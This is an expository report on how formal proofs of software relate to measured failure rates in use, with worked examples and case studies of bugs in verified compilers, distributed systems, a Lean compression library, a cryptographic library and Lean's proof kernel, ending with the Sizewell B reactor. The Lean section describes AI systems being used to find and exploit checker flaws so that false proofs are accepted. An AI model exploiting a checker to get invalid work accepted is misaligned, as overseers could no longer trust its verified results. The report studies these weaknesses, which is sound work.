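# Formal guarantees of verified systems and their measured failure rates in deployment

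## What a proof covers and what a failure rate counts

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a precise specification of its task. Engineers apply it to hardware, security protocols and distributed software, and researchers have more recently adapted it to neural networks (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, *When to Trust AI*, 2023). Reliability engineers count how often the same systems fail on the work that people actually give them, and report the result as a failure rate.

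Neither a proof nor a failure rate can replace the other. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody will ever supply, if its assumptions hold. A failure rate covers only the inputs the system receives, weighted by how often they arrive, but it counts every failure, whether or not a proof addressed it. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a verified system therefore needs to know how much of its use the proof covers and what happens in the rest.

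### The basic terms, for a pump controller

A small example with invented figures introduces the terms. An electronic controller sets the speed of a pump that pushes water into a network of pipes. When a valve closes downstream, the pressure rises, and the controller has to slow the pump before a pipe bursts. Each valve closing is one *demand*, an occasion on which the system must act.

A *specification* states precisely what the system must do, and every proof is relative to one. The pump's specification requires that if a valve closes while the pressure is between 2 and 8 bar, the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. In the general form given by Kwiatkowska and Zhang, a property consists of a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output, and a *proof* establishes that every input that meets the precondition leads to an output that meets the postcondition. A verification tool may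 instead find an input that violates the property and return it as a witness, or it may stop without a result. A tool is sound if the properties it reports as proved do hold.

The *certified region* is the set of inputs or situations for which someone has proved the property, under stated assumptions. Here it is all valve closings at a pressure from 2 to 8 bar. The proof covers every one of them, which no amount of testing could do. It does not cover a closing at 8.5 bar, though the controller may handle that well too.

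The *trusted base* is everything the proof takes for granted: the hardware, the runtime, the compiler, the proof checker, and any unverified code around the verified part. For the pump, the proof also assumes that the pressure sensor is accurate to 0.1 bar and that the motor responds within half a second. A real example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to seL4's own summary of its proofs, the C code does exactly what the specification requires and nothing more. The page *What the Proofs Assume* lists what this depends on, including untampered hardware running within its operating conditions. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the proof, adds about 600 lines of assembly code to the list and tells readers to study the assumptions, because faults can still occur in the parts the proof takes for granted.

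The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs, or demands, that a system meets in actual use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes it as a function P_op, where P_op(x) is the probability of demand x. Two waterworks with identical controllers can have different profiles if one closes its valves at a steady 5 bar and the other is at the foot of a hill, where the pressure is often close to 8 bar.

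The *failure rate* is the share of demands on which the system fails, or the number of failures per hour or per mile, under the operational profile. For a program that always responds to the same demand in the same way, Zhao's formula adds up P_op(x) over all the demands x that end in failure. Testers decide which demands those are with a procedure called an *oracle*, which can be wrong. The unit also matters, because the time between failures depends on how often the system is used. At 2 failures in 10,000 demands, a pump with 50 demands a day fails about every 100 days, and one with a single demand a week fails about once in 96 years.

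### Splitting the failure rate at the edge of the proof

Assurance work on software consists largely of static analysis, in which people examine requirements, specifications and code. Failure concerns software in execution. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that assurance therefore bears on the probability of failure only indirectly. For a system with a certified region, an elementary identity makes the connection explicit. Every demand falls either inside the region or outside it, so

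P(failure) = P(inside) × P(failure given inside) + P(outside) × P(failure given outside).

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses the general form of this sum to assess workflows that combine several language models. The assessor divides the possible demands into any number of disjoint groups, assesses a failure probability for each, and weights these probabilities by the operational profile. Rushby and colleagues apply the same law of probability to the split between fault-free and faulty software. The fault-free term is zero because fault-free software does not fail.

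In the pump's formula, P(failure given inside) is zero if the specification is right, so that a pump that meets it does not fail, and if every assumption in the trusted base holds at the moment of the demand. Only the outside term then remains, and since P(failure given outside) cannot exceed 1, the failure rate is at most P(outside).

Suppose that 1% of valve closings happen below 2 or above 8 bar, and that the controller fails on 2% of these. The failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000. The proof and the profile alone establish only an upper bound of 1 in 100, which is fifty times higher. To find the actual rate, someone has to test or analyse the closings that the proof doesn't cover.

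The failure rate can change while the code and the proof stay the same. If the waterworks changes its routine so that 5% of closings fall outside the certified region instead of 1%, and the controller still fails on 2% of them, the rate rises from 2 to 10 in 10,000. A larger certified region may reduce the failure rate less than its size suggests. If the engineers extend the proof to 9 bar, they halve the uncovered share from 1% to 0.5%. But if all the failures occurred above 9 bar, the rate stays at 2 in 10,000, and the controller fails on 4% of the uncovered closings.

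### Three ways for a verified system to fail

A verified system can fail because an input is outside the certified region, the specification is wrong or missing, or an assumption is broken. The failure rate of 2 in 10,000 above comes entirely from inputs outside the region.

The pump's specification allows up to 10 bar. If one old stretch of pipe bursts at 9, the controller can meet the specification on every demand and still flood a street. If one covered demand in 5,000 takes the pressure in that stretch past 9 bar, the error in the specification adds about 2 in 10,000 to the failure rate. The specification is also incomplete, since a controller that never starts the motor would satisfy it and leave the town without water. Testers who use the specification as their oracle will record all of these failures as successes.

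Suppose the proof's assumptions break on 1 in 1,000 of the demands inside the region, because the sensor sticks or the motor responds late, and the controller fails on a tenth of those. These failures add 0.99 × 0.001 × 0.1, or about 1 in 10,000, to the failure rate. Together with the 2 in 10,000 from outside the region, the total is about 3 in 10,000 if the specification is correct. The ceiling must now include the covered demands on which an assumption breaks, which raises it slightly, from 1 in 100 to about 1.1 in 100. There is no such ceiling for a wrong specification, because nobody knows in advance how many covered demands it affects.

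*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop on safe learning systems, warns that systems can fail when a model's assumptions do not hold in practice, and calls for making those assumptions explicit. Operators can then monitor them. If a waterworks knows that the proof requires a sensor accurate to 0.1 bar, it can fit a second sensor and count the disagreements as a basis for estimating the 1 in 1,000. Such estimates need some caution because the causes of failure can be linked. A surge far above 8 bar might damage the sensor, and the accuracy assumption would then be false during many ordinary demands.

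### Universal, existence and prevalence claims

Much confusion about verified systems comes from treating claims of different logical form as interchangeable. A proof can establish a *universal claim*, which is that no input in a stated set causes a failure. A single demonstration can establish an *existence claim*, which is that at least one input or situation causes a failure. A *prevalence claim* concerns how often failures occur under a stated distribution of inputs, and establishing one requires knowledge of how the system is used.

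Some inferences from one form of claim to another are valid. If a universal claim about the certified region is true, the prevalence of failure inside that region is zero under any profile. If the prevalence is above zero, some failing input exists. A single counterexample refutes a universal claim. For example, the claim about the pump would be false if, with every assumption in force, a valve closed at 6 bar and the pressure then reached 11.

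The same counterexample is little evidence of how often the system fails. In Zhao's formula, a failing demand x contributes its own probability P_op(x) to the failure rate, so the rate is at least that large, but P_op(x) is usually unknown. If x cannot occur in use, it contributes zero. For example, a tester might make the controller fail by feeding it a series of pressure readings that no real pipe could produce. That would refute the claim that the controller is safe for every series of readings without changing the failure rate. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) defines the operational profile as a probability density over the inputs. When inputs vary continuously, any single point has probability zero under such a density, so a counterexample affects the rate only if neighbouring inputs fail too.

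A low failure rate also does not prove that a system works correctly on every input. A controller may run for a century without failing even though some input would make it fail.

A percentage can also be mistaken for a prevalence claim. Quantitative verification, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang mention, computes the proportion of inputs that satisfy a property. If a controller meets its postcondition on 97% of all pressure readings, the remaining 3% may occur in one demand in a million or in half of all demands. The proportion equals the success rate only when the operational profile makes all readings equally likely.

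In ordinary software, a count of known bugs is a poor guide to reliability because some faults cause failures far less often than others. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years on average. In Zhao's illustration, removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. For the same reason, Zhao distinguishes debug testing, in which testers favour hard and suspicious cases to find faults, from acceptance testing, in which they treat the system as if it were in service so that they can support a claim about future failures.

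### Clean tests and the rule of three

Acceptance tests of a good system often produce no failures, but they still give an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) starts from the same expression. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

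By this rule, 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) puts the exact requirement at 2,995 trials for 1 in 1,000 and 299 for 1 in 100. The 95% describes the test procedure, meaning that if the true rate were above 1 in 1,000, fewer than one in twenty such test campaigns would finish without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

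After 30 clean trials, the bound is about 1 in 10 however good the controller is, so it is not an estimate of the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody observed. A short campaign can also easily miss a small failure rate. The pump controller, with its 2 failures in 10,000 demands, would pass 3,000 trials without a failure about 55% of the time, and the rule requires 15,000 clean trials to support a claim of 2 in 10,000.

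The rule holds when trials are independent and drawn from the operational profile, and the oracle detects every failure. Salako and Zhao write in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that independence is a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and both the system and its environment reset between them. Their paper on possibly correlated tests gives several reasons to doubt it for other systems. Inputs often change gradually, so once they enter a range where the system fails, they tend to stay there for several runs. A failed run can corrupt the program's internal state, making the next failure more likely. Conditions can also grow steadily harsher, as they do for an aircraft in a storm.

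Kaur corrects for clustered trials by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. If the 3,000 pump trials consist of 300 groups of ten similar valve closings, with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The campaign is equivalent to about 1,580 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1.9 in 1,000. Kaur treats this only as a first approximation, and Salako and Zhao warn that in the worst case even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

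Unrepresentative inputs are a worse problem, because running more trials does not fix it. Kaur imagines failures concentrated among inputs that testers almost never try but users nearly always supply. A test with no failures then puts no limit on the failure rate in use, unless some further argument connects the test inputs to the real ones. If the pump's testers try only pressures from 2 to 8 bar, they will see no failures as long as the specification and the assumptions hold, but the controller will still fail in service at a rate of 2 in 10,000.

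Testers may deliberately depart from the profile if they correct for it afterwards. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to re-weight the results by comparing each class of cases' share of the tests with its modelled probability in use. Suppose that half of 3,000 pump trials lie outside the certified region, that the model gives such cases a 1% probability in use, and that 30 of those 1,500 trials fail while none of the others do. The raw failure share is 1%, but the re-weighted estimate is 0.01 × 30/1,500, or 2 in 10,000. Any error in the modelled probabilities carries over into the estimate.

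Undetected failures also weaken the bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, advises readers of a trial that reports no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. If the pump's oracle detects only half of all failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support a bound of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the specification is wrong and the oracle relies on it, the oracle may detect none of the resulting failures, however many trials are run.

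A proof can save a great deal of testing where its conditions hold. If a better controller than the one above is given all 3,000 trials on demands outside the certified region and none fails, P(failure given outside) is at most 1 in 1,000. With 1% of demands outside, the overall failure rate is then at most 1 in 100,000. Supporting the same figure with trials drawn from the whole operational profile would take 300,000 trials. The saving depends on the 1% figure, which comes from the profile, and it leaves the specification and the trusted base untested inside the region. If broken assumptions there caused a failure on 1 in 10,000 demands, as in the earlier calculation, that rate alone would be ten times the bound, and none of the 3,000 trials could reveal it.

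## Verified software under test: where the bugs were found

Several teams have tested verified software hard enough to learn whether its failures come from inputs the proofs don't cover, wrong specifications or broken assumptions. The earliest large effort was on compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler is part of the trusted base of most other verified software, because a proof about source code is of little use if the compiler translates that code wrongly.

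### Random programs for C compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. A test harness compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums they print of the program's global variables. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler has made an error, and with three or more compilers a majority vote indicates which, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance. The method would miss an error that all the compilers shared, but the team never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

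The comparison works only if each program has a single correct meaning. The C standard of 1999 leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer, and in 52 other cases lets the compiler choose. Csmith builds a program piece by piece from a grammar, picking each piece at random from a table of probabilities. To avoid these cases, it analyses which variables each new piece could read or write and where its pointers could point, and discards unsafe pieces. Where this analysis is not enough, Csmith adds checks that run with the program. The team tuned 80 of the probabilities by hand so that the programs contained a balanced mix of loops, arithmetic and pointers.

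Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs were in the middle end, which optimises a program before the compiler generates machine code.

CompCert was one of the 11 compilers tested. Its developers have proved that the compiled program behaves as the source program does, but at the time the proof did not cover the front end, which first processes the source code. Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs there. In one, CompCert treated a signed comparison as unsigned, so a function that should have returned 1 returned 0. The main developer responded partly by extending the proof to C's implicit conversions between number types.

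Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The description set no limit on the size of a number in one instruction, but the real instruction has only 16 bits for it. CompCert produced that instruction with the value −44,432, which does not fit. The proof was correct relative to the description. The assembler, a separate unverified program, rejected the instruction before it could run.

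The team found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers, but none in CompCert's proved optimisation passes. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could find no wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version. Csmith's programs contain no strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, so this result does not cover those features.

### Three distributed systems

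*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes that each run across several servers. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service in agreement so that the service survives a server crash. Chapar is a replicated data store designed to ensure that clients never see an update before the earlier updates it depends on. In each system, a thin layer of mostly unproved code, the *shim layer*, connects the proved code to the network and the disk.

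The team read the source code and specifications, and compared each system with the others and with known bugs in unverified systems. They also ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds a system random or disturbed inputs. Theirs duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and injected operating-system errors. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
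| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Proved protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, and some lost or corrupted data. Verdi, for example, deleted its old disk snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite newer data with older data.

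The other five bugs did not make the existing servers return wrong results, but they weakened the guarantee. When the underlying prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool parsed the output incorrectly and reported that any program had passed, even one that contained a false assertion. This happened in practice because the distributed package mixed 64-bit and 32-bit files, which prevented the prover from starting.

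IronFleet's specification also did not require the server to execute each request exactly once, although the server did. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled exactly-once execution by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug, because in their understanding the consistency property they had proved did not include exactly-once execution.

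One of the eleven shim-layer bugs is harder to classify. Verdi's developers generate executable code automatically from the verified source, and one generated function ran out of stack memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The study attributes the crash to the runtime because the proof did not cover memory use, though to an operator it would have looked like verified code crashing.

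Fonseca and colleagues searched the proved protocols for errors for more than eight months and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one of these. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger, have many more users and had their bugs counted by a different method. Even so, the difference in protocol bugs suggests that the proofs removed a kind of error that experienced developers still make.

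Protocol bugs made up about 2% of the same sample, while storage and management tools accounted for 390 bugs, or 70%. A proof of the protocol alone would therefore have left most of the reported bugs in place, although the sample does not show how often each one caused a failure.

The study attributes the difference to redundancy. A verified component can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the checking tool, happens to hide it. In the shim layer, a single mistake is enough. MIT CSAIL's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, adds that the verified parts may still contain undiscovered bugs.

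The bugs were concentrated at the edge of the proof partly because of where the team looked. They excluded the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware, so they could not have counted many bugs deeper in the trusted base. These exclusions don't explain the absence of protocol bugs, since the team did search the protocols.

### A compression library and a misleading title

The pattern recurred in April 2026 with lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool that checks proofs mechanically. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. This would also be true of two functions that left the data unchanged, so the theorem does not by itself guarantee any compression.

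The kirancodes.me blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent based on Claude tested the library. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not assume the code was correct and give up early. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, on tasks such as extracting archives and decompressing raw data. It also used tools that detect memory errors and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

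In 105,823,818 executions, the agent found no memory errors in the proved code. It found two bugs elsewhere:

- The Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, could miscalculate the size of a very large array. It then reserved a few bytes of memory and read far more data into them. This overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to that date.
- The archive parser trusted the file size given in an archive's header. A file of 156 bytes that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this parser.

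The tests found no faulty proof, although the post's title suggests one. Weissenbacher (2026) objected to the title in a social-media discussion, pointing out that the problems were in the parser and the runtime. The post itself also places both bugs outside what the proofs cover, and it calls the lack of bugs found in the application code the remarkable result.

The title is easier to defend as a statement about the whole program. Anyone using lean-zip to open archives would have run the parser and the runtime along with the proved code, and some inputs made that program crash. The crashes refute the claim that lean-zip as a whole is free of implementation bugs, which is how the post summarises the publicity for it, but not the theorem about compressing and decompressing. The post first describes the tested code as purely verified, although it included the unproved archive parser, so the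 boundary between proved and unproved code was evidently easy to misjudge.

The clean result from 105 million executions covers only crashes and memory errors, because the agent's tools looked for those. It does not show that the program recovers the original data. The agent's own summary attributed the result largely to Lean's type system, which rules out many memory errors in ordinary Lean programs, even those with no theorems proved about them. The result is therefore evidence about the language as much as about the proofs.

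### Proofs that the build did not check

A dispute over the cryptographic library libcrux brought to light errors closer to the proofs themselves. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, which includes verified code for the encryption standard ML-KEM. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", describes three errors in material that Cryspen had documented as verified. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, but it gives the file, line and a worked counterexample or correction for each error.

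Two of the errors were in the mathematical specification. In one, someone had copied a rounding constant from a neighbouring formula, so at one setting the specification decompressed 0 to 832 instead of 0. Because the program used the correct formula, a full attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed.

The third error was a lemma (an intermediate step in a proof) that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit into a single bit. No sound checker would accept it, but the default build settings made the checker accept that module without checking it. Symbolic Software found no automated run that changed this setting. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module as verified for correctness.

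Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* responds to earlier criticism by saying that not all of libcrux is verified and that its repository records what has been proved for each module. If Symbolic Software is right, that record was wrong for at least some modules. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that sides with Kobeissi, places the other four inside the verified boundary. Even by these critics' count, most of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code.

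### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The errors in libcrux went undetected because they were in parts the checker did not check. In July 2026, by contrast, Lean's *kernel* accepted a false proof. The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks every finished proof, so users who trust it do not have to trust the tools that produced the proof.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar used AI to help produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, and published it. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction three days later and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the flaw in Lean's kernel would have let someone "prove" any theorem.

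The kernel skipped a check on one part of a certain kind of data definition, so an expression that broke Lean's rules could go unnoticed there. The fault was in the kernel's code, and the logic it implements was sound. Ordinary Lean source could not trigger the bug, because an earlier processing stage catches such expressions. Triggering it required a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

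Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), nanoda did not have the kernel's flaw, but the week-old copy that accepted the proof had an unrelated bug, which its developers had since fixed. The proof used an expression that the kernel never inspected and that copy of nanoda wrongly accepted.

Jonathan Brossard concluded in a public security advisory that independently rechecking a proof had not been sufficient against this flaw (Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). The Lean developers maintain that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two separate bugs. Their argument is strongest for accidental errors. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one invalid proof in 1,000, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. This calculation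 does not apply to a proof constructed to pass both checkers, and developers cannot count on the errors being independent. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes another kernel flaw, also since fixed, for which the false proof again passed nanoda.

These events change what an assessor can mean by the probability that a proof is valid. Suppose that a share *i* of the proofs people submit is invalid, and that the checker accepts all valid proofs and a share *a* of the invalid ones. The share of accepted proofs that are invalid is then

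*ia* / (*ia* + 1 − *i*).

If half of the submitted proofs are invalid and the checker accepts one invalid proof in a million, about one accepted proof in a million is invalid. If the people submitting invalid proofs know of a flaw in the same checker and always exploit it, *a*, the fraction of invalid proofs accepted, is 1, and half of the accepted proofs are invalid. The probability that an accepted proof is invalid therefore depends on where the proofs come from, much as a failure rate depends on the operational profile.

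The July flaw probably made little difference to proofs that people write in good faith, since it was so hard to trigger by accident. AI systems that search for anything the checker will accept test it harder. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) records a separate kernel flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol, and an OpenAI researcher used the company's internal models to exploit two of the flaws fixed in August. Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, said of the July flaw that this was "going to keep happening".

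If an assessor sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that a program's proof is invalid, this doubt adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the assessor's probability that the program fails on a given demand. It adds less if the program might be correct even with an invalid proof.

The kernel flaw and the bugs in lean-zip have different consequences. The runtime overflow can make a running program fail even when every proof about it is valid, whereas the kernel flaw does not change running programs but may have let someone rely on a false theorem about them. Developers can rerun old proofs on a corrected kernel, as Brossard advises, to check whether those proofs depended on the flaw. A runtime fix helps users only after developers rebuild and redistribute the programs.

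Rechecking matters most where proofs serve as official evidence. Brossard notes that the highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires a mathematical proof that the implementation corresponds to its specification. He argues that nobody should rely on such evidence from an affected version of Lean until it has been rechecked. He wrote in his advisory of 2 August that no stable release contained the fix, but according to Lean's notes, a release with the fix came out on 28 July.

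The official Lean kernel runs on the Lean runtime, so the two are not fully separate. The August release fixed a memory error in the runtime that could be extended into a proof of a contradiction on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Checkers that do not use that runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes another way to produce a false proof, without any flaw in the kernel. Lean's compiled code for one string function gave a different result from the function's logical definition, and the company used the mismatch to "prove" the theorem. The trick requires an option that adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean lists this dependence when a user asks which axioms a proof relies on. Neural network verifiers have a related gap between exact arithmetic and the floating-point arithmetic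 of real machines.

### From bug locations to failure rates

Knowing where bugs cluster helps testers decide what to test. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests only for the unproved parts, usually a few hundred lines at the boundary, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs the team found. Bug locations alone do not show how often a system fails in service.

For lean-zip, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 3 memory errors per 100 million executions of the proved code. But fuzzer inputs are neither independent nor representative of normal use. The agent's fuzzer makes new inputs by altering earlier ones, so many of them are similar.

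The correction for clustered trials that Kaur uses shows how large the effect could be. The campaign started from 359 seed files, with an average of about 295,000 executions per seed. If the executions descending from one seed form a cluster with a correlation of only 0.01, the 105.8 million trials are equivalent to about 36,000 independent ones. The bound then rises almost 3,000-fold, from 3 in 100 million to about 8 in 100,000. The correlation of 0.01 is invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real one.

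Fuzzers also deliberately choose unusual inputs, while most people open well-formed archives, so a fuzzer's crash rate may be far above the rate in ordinary use. It may also be far below that rate, because the average execution, with 16 fuzzers running for 19 hours, took about a hundredth of a second, which is too short to reveal failures that develop over days or need very large files. If a web service accepts archives from strangers, an attacker can send the same 156-byte file repeatedly, so the failure rate depends on what the attacker does.

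Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs generated by Csmith through successive versions of GCC and LLVM. Over the range of versions, the share of programs that crashed each compiler fell at least a thousandfold. However, they note that they could make the crash rate as high as they liked by having Csmith favour code that triggers known bugs. The trend is useful for comparing versions on the same programs, but the percentages do not show how often programs written by people crash the compilers.

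Even similar bugs can cause failures at very different rates. Three of Verdi's bugs appeared when a server had been offline and needed to catch up. One required a backlog of about 200 requests, another about 2,500, and the stack overflow more than 500,000. In a service that handles 100 requests a second, these backlogs correspond to outages of about 2 seconds, about 25 seconds and more than 83 minutes. To estimate how often each bug would cause a failure, an operator would need the distribution of outage lengths, which a list of bugs does not include.

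*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 systems, from compilers and operating systems to aircraft and railway software. A system counts as deployed in the survey if it is publicly available on the web or if there is strong evidence that several users run it in production. A publicly available system may have few users, so a system can count as deployed without much field experience.

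Huang and colleagues describe each system under ten headings, including the properties proved, the tools, the effort and the lessons learned, but none is for failure rates or counts of failures in service. For proprietary systems, they rely on interviews with the developers and on documents that the developers often wrote themselves. They avoid the term "bug-free" because any proof depends on its specification and assumptions.

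Some of the bugs are known to have reached users. One that Kobeissi places in unverified code caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. For ordinary compilers, Yang and colleagues count at least eight cases in which application developers independently reported a wrong-code bug that Csmith had already found. Estimating a failure rate would also require the number of messages decrypted or programs compiled over the same period, and a reliable count of the failures that nobody noticed.

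## The Sizewell B reactor protection system: turning confidence in correctness into a probability

Before a reactor's safety systems go into service, a regulator has to judge how often they will fail, and a count of bugs does not give that rate. Regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Suffolk, England, where software would decide when to shut the reactor down. The difficulty of assessing that software prompted Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, to develop a method that converts confidence that a program has no faults into a bound on its failure rate.

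### Two ways to shut down a reactor

Sizewell B has two systems that monitor the plant for events such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant. Each such event is called a demand, and the correct response is to *trip* the reactor, which brings it to a safe state. The Primary Protection System runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages redundant equipment. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that software this complex had no faults, so the requirement allowed it to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The Secondary Protection System is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software. Either system can trip the reactor alone.

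A minister told the UK Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against "the less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). The software would therefore be the only protection against the rarest faults. According to The Independent, the British Computer Society considered the software too long and complex to be completely reliable and called for an upgrade of the secondary system.

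Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that the whole protection system must fail no more than once in 10 million demands. If the primary system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, the secondary system has to reduce the failure rate by another factor of 10,000.

### Why the two failure rates cannot be multiplied

If the secondary system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, multiplying its failure rate by the primary system's gives 1 in 10 million. This is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Programs written by separate teams with no contact can still fail together, because some demands are harder to handle than others. When one program fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

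Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each program then fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and multiplying gives 1 in a million. But even if the two fail independently among the hard demands, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or 1 in 10,000. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB),

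where θA and θB give, for each demand, the probability that a program developed for channel A or B would fail on it. The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both. In the example it is 99 times as large as the product.

Experiments can't easily establish how large this term is. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991; journal version 1993) considers three programs that vote on each output. Each runs once a second and fails on one execution in a million. If they fail independently, the system's failure probability is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. To narrow this range, testers would have to measure how often two programs fail together. Two simultaneous failures make the system fail, so that rate must be no higher than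 the system's target failure rate, and measuring it takes just as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly.

### How far testing can go

The rule of three gives a 95% bound. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands needs about 4,600 demands without a failure. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version of Sizewell's primary system to support this claim.

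A reactor protection system suits this kind of testing unusually well. Operators normally reset it after each trip, so every demand starts from the same state and the trials can be independent. The results are easy to judge because every simulated event should end in a trip. Choosing representative demands is harder, because testers need to know which events can occur, how often, and how temperatures, pressures and flows then change. After any failure, engineers correct the software and restart the testing.

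A claim of 1 failure in 10 million demands at the same confidence would need about 46 million simulated demands. Years in service add little evidence, because a reactor rarely needs its protection system. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, assume two demands a year for such a system, or 60 over 30 years. By the rule of three, even 60 demands without a failure would only support a claim that the system fails on at most 1 demand in 20.

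Civil aviation has a far stricter target of one *catastrophic failure* (one that prevents continued safe flight and landing) in a billion flight hours. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains where the figure comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten subsystems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, and none of these 100 kinds of failure should occur in the life of the fleet, each kind can occur at most about once in a billion hours.

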